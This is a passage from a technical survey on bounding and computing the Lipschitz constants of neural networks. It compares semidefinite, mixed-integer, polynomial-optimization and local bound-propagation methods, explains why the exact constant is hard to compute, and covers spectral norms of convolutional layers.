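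The column for Combettes and Pesquet's averaged bound in Xu and Sivaranjani's results must be wrong. Its values are about half of LipSDP-Layer's, which would make the averaged bound the most accurate method on small networks. With one hidden layer, the averaged bound is at least half the product bound. The product bound for the two-layer network with 20 units is 1.020, so the averaged bound must be at least 0.510, but the paper lists 0.469. Doubling the listed values brings nearly all of them to within rounding error of LipSDP-Layer's, so a factor of 2 is probably missing.

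### Better closed formulas

Syed and Hu start from the observation that ECLipsE-Fast's choice of $\lambda_k$ has no direct connection to the final bound. The recursion works with any diagonal $\Lambda_k$ for which

$$\Lambda_k^{-1}\succ\tfrac12\Gamma_k,\qquad\Gamma_k=M_kP_{k-1}^{-1}M_k^\top,$$

and there are many ways to satisfy this without a solver. They propose four:

- ECLipsE-SN uses $\lambda_k=c_k/s_k$ with any $c_k$ between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-Fast is the case $c_k=1$. On the absolute value network, the bound is $\sqrt{2/c_1}$, which approaches 1 as $c_1$ approaches 2.
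- ECLipsE-GC gives each unit its own multiplier, $c_k$ divided by the sum of the absolute values in that unit's row of $\Gamma_k$. By the Gershgorin circle theorem, which locates eigenvalues using such row sums, this always satisfies the condition. It needs no spectral norms for the hidden layers.
- ECLipsE-GCS rescales the rows and columns of $\Gamma_k$ before adding them up.
- ECLipsE-Shift deals with the diagonal of $\tfrac12\Gamma_k$ separately and applies a spectral norm only to what remains.

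None of the four is always the best, so Syed and Hu suggest combining them. Every result is a valid bound, so one can keep the smallest.

Because of the condition on $\Lambda_k$, ECLipsE-Fast also tolerates most underestimates from power iteration, unlike the product bound. An estimate of $s_k$ up to 50% too low still gives a valid $\lambda_k$, as long as the recursion then uses that same $\lambda_k$. Only the last norm, which gives $\gamma$, must not be underestimated.

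### Eigenvalue methods and the comparison in 2026

A different approach, EP-LipSDP, keeps the whole LipSDP problem but turns its matrix constraint into an eigenvalue optimization problem with the same optimal bound. The LipDiff algorithm can then solve this problem with gradient-type steps, which need much less memory than a standard semidefinite solver.

Early results were poor. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipDiff on two A100 graphics processors, it returned 1.7 times the product bound for 20 layers of 80 units and 2.6 million times the product bound for 50 layers of 40 units. The exact optimum never exceeds the product bound, so the algorithm must have stopped far from the optimum.

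Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, had much better results with the same algorithm. Bin Hu, one of the authors, also helped to develop LipDiff. The paper studies neural networks inside feedback loops and computes an upper bound on the loop's gain, meaning how strongly the loop can amplify a disturbance. In the simplest of its tests, the only thing that enters the calculation about the network is its Lipschitz bound, so on the same network a lower gain means a tighter Lipschitz bound. The networks have 50 units per layer, and a laptop with 16 GB of memory did the computation:

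| Lipschitz method | Gain, 20 layers | Gain, 100 layers | Gain, 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP-LipSDP | 7.40 | 7.35 | out of memory |
| ECLipsE | 7.86 | 7.67 | over 1 hour |
| ECLipsE-GC | 9.28 | 9.47 | 7.61 |
| ECLipsE-GCS | 9.38 | 9.86 | 7.61 |
| ECLipsE-Shift | 10.44 | 14.42 | 9.53 |
| ECLipsE-SN | 10.75 | 14.74 | 10.61 |

The ranking at 20 and 100 layers was the same in a second feedback loop with five state variables. At 5,000 layers, or 250,000 units, only the closed formulas finished, and ECLipsE-GC and ECLipsE-GCS were the tightest of them. But the ranking of the closed formulas depends on the network. For a small spacecraft-docking controller with two hidden layers of 256 units, ECLipsE-Shift gave a gain of 2.01 and ECLipsE-GC gave 2.08. EP-LipSDP was again the best, with 1.79.

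Wang and colleagues also solved the feedback problem by putting the inequalities for all the network's units directly into the semidefinite program for the loop, instead of reducing the network to a single Lipschitz bound. This lowered the gain for the docking controller from 1.79 to 1.15. For the networks with 50 units per layer, that program ran out of memory at 80 layers.

All the LipSDP bounds in this section are Euclidean and hold for every pair of inputs. Other programs bound the constant for $\ell_\infty$ changes. ECLipsE-Gen-Local adapts the layer-by-layer recursion to a limited region of inputs, where many ReLU units stay on or stay off throughout.

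## ReLU networks: exact values and bounds over a limited region

LipSDP and its relatives let every hidden unit take any slope in its range, whatever the other units do. The exact Lipschitz constant depends on which combinations of slopes can occur together. For a ReLU network there are finitely many, because each unit is either on (slope 1) or off (slope 0). The list of units that are on at a given input is the activation pattern, and all inputs with the same pattern share one Jacobian. The constant is therefore

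$$L(f)=\max_{\sigma\ \text{achievable}}\big\|M_K\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_{K-1})\cdots\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1)\,M_1\big\|.$$

Checking whether a single pattern is achievable is easy with a linear program. Once the pattern is fixed, the value entering each unit (its pre-activation) is an affine function of the input, so the pattern is achievable exactly when a list of strict linear inequalities has a solution. But the number of achievable patterns can be very large. With one layer of 20 units and two inputs, at most 211 of the $2^{20}$ patterns can occur, because 20 lines cut the plane into at most 211 pieces, whereas with 20 inputs all $2^{20}$ can occur.

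### Why the exact constant is NP-hard

Scaman and Virmaux prove hardness with a very plain network, a sum of $n$ ReLU units with $n$ inputs:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^n\mathrm{ReLU}(a_k^\top x).$$

If the vectors $a_k$ are linearly independent, the pre-activations can take any values, so every pattern is achievable. The gradient is the sum of the $a_k$ whose units are on. Finding the Euclidean constant thus means choosing a subset of the vectors with the longest possible sum. In squared form,

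$$L(f)^2=\max_{\sigma\in\{0,1\}^n}\sigma^\top H\sigma,\qquad H_{kl}=a_k^\top a_l.$$

Every positive definite matrix $H$ arises in this way from some set of vectors. Maximizing such a quadratic form over the cube $[0,1]^n$ is a known NP-hard problem, and because the form is convex, its maximum lies at a corner, where every $\sigma_k$ is 0 or 1. A fast algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would therefore solve the quadratic problem too. (The published proof calls $\sigma^\top H\sigma$ the spectral norm. It is the square of the norm, which makes no difference to the argument.)

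### Mixed-integer programming

NP-hardness doesn't rule out exact answers for small networks. LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, writes the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Suppose a unit's pre-activation $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, and let the binary variable $a$ record whether the unit is on. The constraints

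$$0\le y\le ua,\qquad z\le y\le z-l(1-a)$$

force $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The slopes need a similar trick. When a slope $g$ with $|g|\le G$ passes backward through the unit, it becomes $w=ag$, and this product is equivalent to the linear constraints $|w|\le Ga$ and $|w-g|\le G(1-a)$. The program then maximizes the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, which is the slope for $\ell_\infty$ input changes.

A solver first lets each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 and solves the resulting linear program, which gives an upper bound. It then splits the problem into the cases $a=0$ and $a=1$, one unit at a time. If it stops early, it still has a valid upper bound. The method needs values for $l$ and $u$, so it works on a bounded region of inputs. Any unit that cannot change state in that region needs no binary variable.

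At $z=0$ the constraints allow both values of $a$. If several units have their kinks at the same inputs, the program's solution can combine slopes that don't occur together in any open region. For example, if the identity is written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the program could have both units on at $x=0$ and return 2 instead of 1. Kinks coincide like this only for a set of weights of measure zero.

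The main limit is network size. Avant and Morgansen (2020), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*, describe mixed-integer programming as very computationally demanding and suited only to very small networks. Plain enumeration also becomes impractical at small sizes. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, tried every combination of slopes in networks with one hidden layer. This took about five seconds with 16 units but had not finished after 20 hours with 64.

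### Approximating the constant is hard too

Jordan and Dimakis proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ constant of ReLU networks with $d$ inputs and one output within a factor of order $d^{1-c}$, for any fixed $c>0$. The hypothesis, that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted it that month with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The theorem as stated therefore does not rule out such an approximation algorithm.

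The conclusion survives, because it also follows from the weaker assumption that P is not equal to NP. To see this, take a graph with $n$ vertices and ask for its largest independent set, meaning the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two. Zuckerman proved in 2006 that approximating the size of this set within a factor of $n^{1-c}$ is NP-hard. Now build a network with one input $x_i$ for each vertex and one extra input $y$. Writing $v^+$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$, let

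$$f(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^n\min(y^+,s_i^+),\qquad s_i=\frac1n\Big(x_i^+-\sum_{j\sim i}x_j^+\Big),$$

where $j\sim i$ means that an edge joins $j$ and $i$. Since $\min(p,q)=p-(p-q)^+$, three hidden layers are enough.

The Lipschitz constant of this network equals the size of the largest independent set. If $s_i>0$, then $x_i^+$ exceeds $x_j^+$ for every neighbour $j$, so two neighbours cannot both have positive $s$. At any input, the nonzero terms therefore correspond to an independent set. Each contributes a gradient of $\ell_1$ norm at most 1, so the total cannot exceed the size of the largest such set. The network attains this bound at the point where $x_i=1$ on a largest independent set, $x_i=-1$ elsewhere and $y=1/(2n)$, because every vertex in that set contributes slope 1 in the direction of $y$.

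The same argument works in every $\ell_p$ norm, including the Euclidean one. It also shows that free slopes can overestimate the constant by a factor of $n$. With free slopes, one can switch on $y^+$ and switch off all the units that subtract from it. This gives a slope of $n$ for every graph, but the true constant is 1 when every vertex is joined to every other.

The exact problem is still NP-hard, because that result does not depend on the refuted hypothesis. The new algorithms for 3-SAT are faster than exponential but not polynomial, and P versus NP remains open. But they remove the standard reason for believing that the exact computation must take fully exponential time.

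### Polynomial optimization for $\ell_\infty$ changes

Most practical methods accept an upper bound. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, start from the free-slope maximum for $\ell_\infty$ changes,

$$\max\big\{t^\top M_1^\top\mathrm{diag}(s_1)M_2^\top\cdots\mathrm{diag}(s_{K-1})M_K^\top:\ 0\le s_k\le1,\ -1\le t\le1\big\}.$$

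The variables $t$ are included because the maximum of $t^\top g$ over this range is the $\ell_1$ norm of $g$. The objective is a polynomial $p$ whose degree is the number of layers. A number $\lambda$ is an upper bound exactly when $\lambda-p$ is nonnegative on the box, and their method, LiPopt, searches for a way to write $\lambda-p$ that makes its nonnegativity obvious.

The absolute value network shows how. Its slope is $s_1-s_2$, so with $t=2a-1$ the polynomial is $p=(2a-1)(s_1-s_2)$. One can check by expanding that

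$$1-p=a(1-s_1)+as_2+(1-a)s_1+(1-a)(1-s_2).$$

All the factors on the right lie between 0 and 1, so $p$ never exceeds 1. The bound is exact.

In general, LiPopt writes $\lambda-p$ as a sum of products with nonnegative weights, where each factor is a variable or one minus a variable, and minimizes $\lambda$. Matching the coefficients of the two polynomials gives linear equations, so this is a linear program. LiPopt-$k$ allows products of up to $k$ factors, where $k$ must be at least the number of layers. As $k$ grows, the bound falls towards the free-slope maximum. It can't go below that maximum, which is taken over all combinations of slopes, including those that no input produces.

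The programs get large quickly. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 units, there are about 1.5 million products for $k=2$ and 930 million for $k=3$. If most weights are zero, many products can be left out, and Latorre and colleagues make use of this. They trained a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and removed 95% of its weights without losing test accuracy. For the output of the digit 8 they report:

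| Method | $\ell_\infty$ value |
|---|---|
| Largest of 50,000 sampled gradients (lower bound) | 84.2 |
| LiPopt-4 | 88.3 |
| LiPopt-3 | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 98.8 |
| Product bound | 691.5 |

The true constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3, so the LiPopt-4 bound is at most 5% too high. Few networks of this size have a constant known so precisely, though this one had to be heavily pruned to make that possible.

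Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, keep the link between a unit's slope and its input, which the free-slope problem throws away. For a pre-activation $z$, output $y$ and slope $v$, they require

$$y(y-z)=0,\quad y\ge z,\quad y\ge0,\qquad v(v-1)=0,\quad (v-\tfrac12)\,z\ge0.$$

The last two conditions make $v$ equal 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. This formulation describes the true constant, except when kinks coincide, which causes the same problem as in LipMIP.

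Chen and colleagues solve the problem approximately with Lasserre's hierarchy. It replaces each product of variables with a new variable and requires the matrix of these new variables to have no negative eigenvalue, as a matrix of actual products would. The first order, known as Shor's relaxation, uses products of two variables. Higher orders use products of more variables, and their bounds approach the true maximum. For a network with 784 inputs, the second order would need matrices with more than 300,000 rows, even after splitting the variables into groups. Their method, HR-2, therefore applies the second order only to small groups, such as one unit's slope and pre-activation, and links the groups with first-order constraints.

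On a random, fully connected network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden units, HR-2 gave an upper bound of 2.68 in 10 seconds, and LiPopt-3 gave 4.68 in 71 seconds. LiPopt-4 ran out of memory. The largest sampled gradient was 1.86. When each unit had only about 20 connections, LiPopt-4 gave the lowest bound, 1.43, compared with 1.45 for HR-2 and 1.55 for LiPopt-3, but HR-2 was about 40 times faster than LiPopt-4.

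### GeoLIP and its guarantee

GeoLIP, a method by Wang and colleagues, is a semidefinite program that bounds the Lipschitz constant for input changes measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, they also show how far this bound can be from the free-slope maximum in the worst case, which none of the comparisons above does.

Let $W$ be the first weight matrix and $u$ the output weights. With $A=W^\top\mathrm{diag}(u)$, the gradient for a pattern $\sigma$ is $A\sigma$, and the goal is to maximize $\|A\sigma\|_1$. The norm equals the maximum of $z^\top A\sigma$ over vectors $z$ with entries $\pm1$. Substituting $\sigma=(r+\tau\mathbf 1)/2$, where $\tau$ and the entries of $r$ are also $\pm1$, gives

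$$\tfrac12\max_{z,r,\tau}\ z^\top A\,(r+\tau\mathbf 1).$$

The extra sign $\tau$ doesn't change the maximum, because flipping all the signs together doesn't change the value. Every term is now a product of two signs. GeoLIP replaces each sign with a unit vector in many dimensions, and each product of signs with the inner product of the corresponding vectors. Signs are unit vectors in one dimension, so the new maximum is at least as large as the original. The inner products form a matrix with ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, and maximizing over such matrices is a semidefinite program.

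Grothendieck's 1956 inequality limits the rise to a factor $K_G$, whose exact value is unknown but below 1.783. For Euclidean changes, the corresponding factor is $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.253$. Wang and colleagues also show that the Euclidean version is the dual of LipSDP-Neuron and gives the same number, so LipSDP's bound for such networks is at most about 25.3% above the free-slope maximum. Guaranteeing a factor smaller than $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ in the Euclidean case is NP-hard, and guaranteeing one smaller than $K_G$ in the other case is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture is true.

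This doesn't conflict with the hardness of approximating the true constant. The guarantee applies only to the maximum over free slopes in networks with one hidden layer, and in the independent-set network that maximum can be $n$ times the true constant.

For deeper networks, GeoLIP adapts the LipSDP inequality. An input change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty\le1$ satisfies $\delta_j^2\le1$ for each input $j$, so the program has a separate multiplier for each input as well as those for the hidden units. Nobody has proved a guarantee for this version.

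The next table gives the $\ell_\infty$ results for trained MNIST networks with one hidden layer. The LipSDP column is the paper's Euclidean bound multiplied by $\sqrt{784}=28$:

| Hidden units | Sampled lower bound | GeoLIP | LiPopt-2 | LipSDP × 28 | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 134.8 | 142.2 | 180.4 | 182.9 | 411.9 |
| 16 | 175.2 | 185.2 | 259.4 | 246.4 | 578.5 |
| 64 | 253.9 | 287.6 | 510.0 | 352.0 | 1,207.7 |
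| 256 | 307.0 | 425.0 | 1,011.7 | 520.5 | 2,697.4 |

For the networks with 8 and 16 units, the upper bound from trying every combination of slopes equals the lower bound from sampling. Both are therefore the true constant, and GeoLIP is about 6% too high on these two networks. From 16 units upward, the bound converted from LipSDP is tighter than LiPopt-2, although Latorre and colleagues dismiss the conversion as rather loose.

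With 256 units, GeoLIP needed 71 seconds per output and LiPopt-2 about 45 minutes. The duality with LipSDP also makes the Euclidean bound faster to compute. For the same network, LipSDP took 758 seconds, while the unit-vector form gave the same bound in 4 seconds.

The gaps are wider for deeper networks. For an eight-layer network with 64 units per layer, the product bound is 82 million and the GeoLIP bound is 8,327, but the largest slope among 200,000 sampled points is only 1,131. The true constant could be anywhere between 1,131 and 8,327.

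### Fixing units on or off

A smaller region of inputs makes the search easier, because many units cannot change state within it. Consider again the network

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2).$$

When input changes are measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the network's global Lipschitz constant is 2, while treating the ReLU slopes as free gives an upper bound of 4. At the input $(1,0)$, the pre-activations are $-1$, 1 and 2. If each input coordinate changes by at most $r$, these pre-activations change by at most $2r$, $2r$ and $3r$, respectively.

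- For $r=0.4$, no pre-activation can reach zero. The first unit stays off and the other two stay on, so the gradient is $(1,0)$ throughout and the local constant is exactly 1.
- For $r=0.6$, the third unit still stays on, but the first two may switch. With free slopes $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the gradient is $(2-\sigma_1-\sigma_2,\ \sigma_1+\sigma_2-1)$. Its entries lie in $[0,2]$ and $[-1,1]$, so the bound is 3. The true local constant is still 1.

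Computing a range for each entry of the Jacobian in this way is called bound propagation. In a deep network, one first works forward from the input region to compute a range for every pre-activation, which takes about as much computation as evaluating the network. These ranges determine the slopes of some units, while the other slopes are only known to lie between 0 and 1. One then multiplies the layers' Jacobians together, keeping a lower and an upper limit for every entry. RecurJac (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2019) computes such limits recursively, layer by layer. Shi and colleagues (2022) combine bound propagation for $\ell_\infty$ changes with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In the example with $r=0.6$, one split is enough. The first unit is on and the second is off when $x_2>x_1$, and the reverse holds when $x_2<x_1$. The gradient is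 $(1,0)$ in both cases, so the bound falls from 3 to 1.

The same ranges can tighten the other methods. LiPopt can replace the limits 0 and 1 on each slope with narrower ones, and LipMIP drops the binary variables of settled units. Chen and colleagues add the limits on the input to their polynomial problem directly. For a trained MNIST network with 500 hidden units, they report these $\ell_\infty$ values for one output:

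| Region | HR-2 | Shor's relaxation | Largest sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Global" | 14.56 | 17.85 | 9.69 |
| Local, radius 0.1 | 12.70 | 16.07 | 8.20 |

The local bound is only 13% lower than the "global" bound and took 5.7 hours to compute, compared with 3.4 hours for the "global" one. For numerical reasons, the "global" region is a box of radius 10 around the origin. The box contains every valid image, but the "global" bound is not proved for inputs outside it.

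Avant and Morgansen have a method for Euclidean changes that takes less computation. For each layer, they find the units that stay off throughout the region, delete the corresponding rows of the weight matrix and take the spectral norm of the remaining matrix. The region's radius times this norm is the radius for the next layer. The method scales to the image classifier AlexNet, and it improves on the product bound most when the region is small. However, units that stay on do not tighten the bound, and the method still multiplies norms layer by layer.

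Their tighter variant accounts for units that switch on only partway from the centre to the edge. It bounds the change in output from the centre, not between arbitrary pairs of points. For a single ReLU on the interval from $-3$ to 1, with centre $-1$, the unit is off for the first half of the way to the upper edge, so the variant gives 1/2. Between any two points from 0 to 1, however, the ratio of output change to input change is 1.

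### ECLipsE-Gen-Local

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* brings this idea into the layer-by-layer semidefinite recursion of ECLipsE. If $w$ is the weight vector of a unit in layer $k$ and $P_{k-1}$ is the recursion's matrix for the layer before it, then

$$\sqrt{w^\top P_{k-1}^{-1}w}$$

is a Lipschitz bound from the input to that unit's pre-activation. Multiplying it by the radius and going that far up and down from the value at the centre gives the unit's range. The range narrows the unit's slope limits, the narrower limits enter the next step of the recursion, and so on. The argument isn't circular, because the ranges in the first layer depend only on the weights.

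Units that stay on throughout the region help tighten the bound as much as units that stay off. If every unit in a layer stays either on or off, the layer is affine over the region, and the algorithm merges it with the next layer into a single matrix. This avoids multiplying the two layers' norms. If this holds for every unit in the network, the network has only one Jacobian in the region, and its norm is the exact Lipschitz constant there.

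For smooth activations, the ranges limit the possible slopes but don't determine them exactly. For example, the slope of tanh between 1 and 2 lies between 0.07 and 0.42. The paper's general rule correctly uses the largest slope over the whole range, but its formula for tanh uses the slope at whichever endpoint is closer to zero. That formula is wrong when zero lies between the endpoints, because the steepest slope is then 1, at zero. An implementation that copies the formula could return a value that is too small.

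In deep networks, the local bound can be far smaller than the product bound. One test uses 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU units with random weights and five inputs. The product bound is $3.07\times10^{10}$, while the norm of the Jacobian at the chosen centre is 0.0015. As the radius shrinks from 5 to 1/3125, the local bound falls by many orders of magnitude and ends up close to 0.0015. Most of the fall happens suddenly, at a radius of 1/25 for the most accurate variant and 1/125 for a faster one with a single multiplier per layer. This is probably because once the units in early layers each stay on one linear piece throughout the region, the ranges in later layers shrink, which keeps the later units on one piece too.

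For a region of radius 1, the most accurate variant gave a bound more than $10^7$ times smaller than LipSDP's on a network with 40 layers of 100 ELU units. Part of that gap arose because LipSDP had to split the network into pieces of ten layers and multiply their bounds to finish in time. For large regions, the local and global bounds are close, and the paper recommends the global methods, which take less computation. Small regions matter most for certifying individual predictions.

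### Why sampling guarantees nothing

The largest sampled gradient norm is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so CLEVER extrapolates from samples. It samples groups of points around an input, records the largest gradient norm in each group and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. It then takes the upper end of the fitted distribution as its estimate of the true maximum.

This assumes that the gradient norm has a smooth upper tail to extrapolate. A ReLU network has finitely many Jacobians, so its gradient norm jumps between finitely many values. Samples can miss the steepest polyhedron, as they can miss the ramps in Goodfellow's staircase, and its steepness can't be inferred from the other polyhedra. The independent-set network gives another reason to doubt sampling, because if a few random gradients reliably came close to its maximum, they would solve an NP-hard problem.

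For example, the $\ell_\infty$ slope of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\dots+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{100})$ at a point is the number of positive coordinates, so the function's Lipschitz constant is 100. A random point around the origin has about 50 positive coordinates, and the most among a million such points is typically about 74. All 100 are positive with probability $2^{-100}$. The product bound is exactly 100 and requires no sampling.

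A more sophisticated search may not find a larger slope. The gradient norm of a ReLU network is constant on each polyhedron, so its own gradient there is zero and gradient ascent can't increase it. Scaman and Virmaux tried simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. On their ten-layer network with two inputs, it found a slope of 5.77, while the largest slope at the data points was 10.04 and a grid search found 17.1.

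## One convolutional layer

Apart from its bias, a convolutional layer is linear, so its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of a matrix, as for a dense layer. The size of this matrix makes the norm hard to compute. For example, the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to a colour image. Singla and Feizi (2019) calculate in *Fantastic Four* that for a 224 by 224 pixel image, the matrix has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns. It has about 120 billion entries, but the layer has only 9,408 weights, which repeat in a regular pattern across the matrix.

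### The matrix of a convolution

Take a signal of four numbers and the kernel $(-1,2,-1)$. Each output is twice an entry minus its two neighbours. At either end of the signal, one neighbour is missing. Circular padding takes it from the opposite end, and zero padding replaces it with 0. The two matrices are

$$C=\begin{bmatrix}2&-1&0&-1\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\-1&0&-1&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad T=\begin{bmatrix}2&-1&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&-1&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

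$C$ is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right and wrapped around. $T$ is a Toeplitz matrix, which is constant along every diagonal. For images, the matrix consists of blocks in a circulant or Toeplitz arrangement, and each block is itself circulant or Toeplitz. Most layers also have several channels, which are separate numbers at each pixel, such as red, green and blue values. The full matrix then contains one such block matrix for each pair of an input channel and an output channel.

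The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are easy. In a circulant matrix, every weight of a filter appears exactly once in each row and each column. Gouk and colleagues therefore add up the absolute values of the weights in the filter $F_{ij}$ from input channel $j$ to output channel $i$, and get

$$\|W\|_\infty=\max_i\sum_j\|F_{ij}\|_1,\qquad\|W\|_1=\max_j\sum_i\|F_{ij}\|_1.$$

For $(-1,2,-1)$, both are 4. Zero padding only removes weights near the edges, so the formulas remain exact if the image is large enough.

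### The exact norm under circular padding

For the spectral norm, start with one channel and a signal of length $n$. The output is $y_j=\sum_pk_p\,x_{j+p}$, with positions counted around the circle. Feed in a complex wave, $x_j=\omega^{uj}$ with $\omega=e^{2\pi i/n}$ and a whole number $u$. Then

$$y_j=\sum_pk_p\,\omega^{u(j+p)}=\Big(\sum_pk_p\,\omega^{up}\Big)x_j.$$

The convolution outputs the same wave multiplied by the number $\hat k(u)$, the Fourier transform of the kernel at frequency $u$. The $n$ waves are orthogonal and have equal norm, so the singular values of the matrix are the absolute values $|\hat k(u)|$, and the largest one is the spectral norm. Some real signal also attains this norm, because a real matrix has the same norm on real and complex vectors.

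For the filter $(-1,2,-1)$, the singular values are $2-2\cos(2\pi u/n)$. If $n$ is even, the largest is 4, and the signal $1,-1,1,-1,\dots$ attains it. If $n=5$, a signal's signs can't alternate all the way around the circle, and the norm is 3.62.

With several channels, let the same wave enter every input channel, with amplitude $a_d$ in channel $d$. Each output channel is again that wave, and its amplitude is a weighted sum of the $a_d$. The layer therefore acts on the vector of amplitudes as a small matrix $P^{(u,v)}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the vertical and horizontal frequencies. The entry of $P^{(u,v)}$ for output channel $c$ and input channel $d$ is the Fourier transform of the filter from $d$ to $c$. Different frequencies never mix, so

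$$\|W\|_2=\max_{u,v}\big\|P^{(u,v)}\big\|_2.$$

This is the main result of *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018), which also shows that the layer's singular values are those of all the small matrices taken together. The paper's code is two lines of NumPy, one for the Fourier transforms and one for the singular values.

For an $n$ by $n$ image with $m$ input and $m$ output channels, the computation takes time of order $n^2m^2(m+\log n)$, whereas decomposing the full matrix takes $n^6m^3$. With $n=32$ and $m=64$, the first expression is about a million times smaller. The computation still requires $n^2$ decompositions, or 50,176 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

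### Zero padding

Most networks use zero padding, for which the waves are no longer singular vectors. For $(-1,2,-1)$ there is still a formula,

$$\|T\|_2=2+2\cos\frac{\pi}{n+1},$$

which gives 3.62 for length 4, 3.73 for length 5 and 3.999 for length 100. The norm approaches 4 but never reaches it.

The circular norm is a common approximation to the zero-padded norm, but it is not always an upper bound. At length 5, the circular norm is 3.62 and the zero-padded norm is 3.73. The circular norm also seems to be smaller than the zero-padded norm for one layer of a trained ResNet-18. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* lists a circular norm of 4.39 for that layer, while power iteration on the zero-padded layer, which approaches the norm from below, gives 4.41. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) adjusts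 the circular singular values to approximate the zero-padded ones.

To solve this problem for a filter that reaches $p$ pixels to each side, we can add a border of $p$ zeros around the image, apply the circular convolution and crop the result to the original size. Any values that wrap around are then zeros from the border, so the result is exactly the zero-padded convolution. Adding zeros and cropping cannot increase a vector's Euclidean norm, so the circular norm at size $n+2p$ is an upper bound on the zero-padded norm at size $n$. For the signal of length 5, the padded length is 7 and the bound is 3.80.

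*Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (Runkel, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) proves this for depthwise convolutions, which apply a separate filter to each channel without mixing channels. The argument also works for any number of channels. For random 3 by 3 filters, the median excess was 17% on 7 by 7 pixel images and 2% on 128 by 128 pixel images. In the trained image classifier MobileNetV2, the excess averaged 2.8% over the 13 depthwise layers whose filters move one pixel at a time.

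### Why reshaping the kernel guarantees nothing

Before these results, spectral regularizers replaced the norm of the convolution with the spectral norm of a smaller matrix, which has one row per output channel containing all the weights that feed into that channel. Yoshida and Miyato proposed penalizing this norm in 2017, and Miyato and colleagues fixed its value to stabilize the training of image generators. For the filter $(-1,2,-1)$, the matrix is a single row with norm $\sqrt6\approx2.45$, but the convolution can stretch a signal by a factor of 4.

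The shortcut computes the norm as if the layer were applied to one patch of the image. But patches overlap, so each pixel contributes to several outputs, and the contributions add up. Gouk and colleagues objected in 2018 that nobody had shown when the shortcut's norm equals the norm of the full layer. They compared the two for random single filters and found very different values every time.

The norm of the reshaped kernel never exceeds that of the layer, provided that the filter fits inside the image, because the reshaped kernel is a set of rows from the full matrix with the zeros left out. For a 3 by 3 filter, it can be too small by a factor of up to 3. For example, a filter of nine ones has a reshaped norm of 3, but it multiplies a constant image by 9. If a regularizer holds the reshaped norm of each of ten such layers at 1, the product bound could be as high as $3^{10}=59{,}049$.

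The true norm matters for proofs, but the shortcut works well for improving accuracy. Sedghi and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and, every 100 steps, reduced all singular values of the convolutional layers above a threshold to that threshold. This lowered the test error from 6.2% to 5.3%. Doing the same to the reshaped kernel, with a different threshold, gave the same best accuracy.

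### Four ways to unfold a kernel

Singla and Feizi found that multiplying the reshaped norm by a constant turns it into a valid upper bound. Let the filters have $h$ rows and $w$ columns, and let $K_{pq}$ be the matrix of weights at position $(p,q)$ in the filter, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. At any frequency, the small matrix $P$ is a sum of the $hw$ matrices $K_{pq}$, each multiplied by a complex number of absolute value 1. Equivalently, $P=MZ$, where $M$ contains the $K_{pq}$ side by side (the reshaped kernel) and $Z$ is a stack of $hw$ identity matrices multiplied by those numbers. $Z$ stretches every vector by exactly $\sqrt{hw}$, so

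$$\|P\|_2\le\sqrt{hw}\,\|M\|_2.$$

For $(-1,2,-1)$, this gives $\sqrt3\cdot\sqrt6\approx4.24$, slightly above the true norm of 4.

Besides placing the $K_{pq}$ side by side, one can stack them on top of each other, or arrange them in a grid with $h$ rows and $w$ columns or in the transposed grid. Each of these four arrangements, called unfoldings, gives a bound of $\sqrt{hw}$ times its norm, and one can keep the smallest bound. For example, the single filter with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ has norm 2 when written as one row or one column, which gives a bound of 4. As a 2 by 2 grid it has norm $\sqrt2$, which gives a bound of $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$. This equals the exact norm of the convolution whenever the image size is a multiple of 4.

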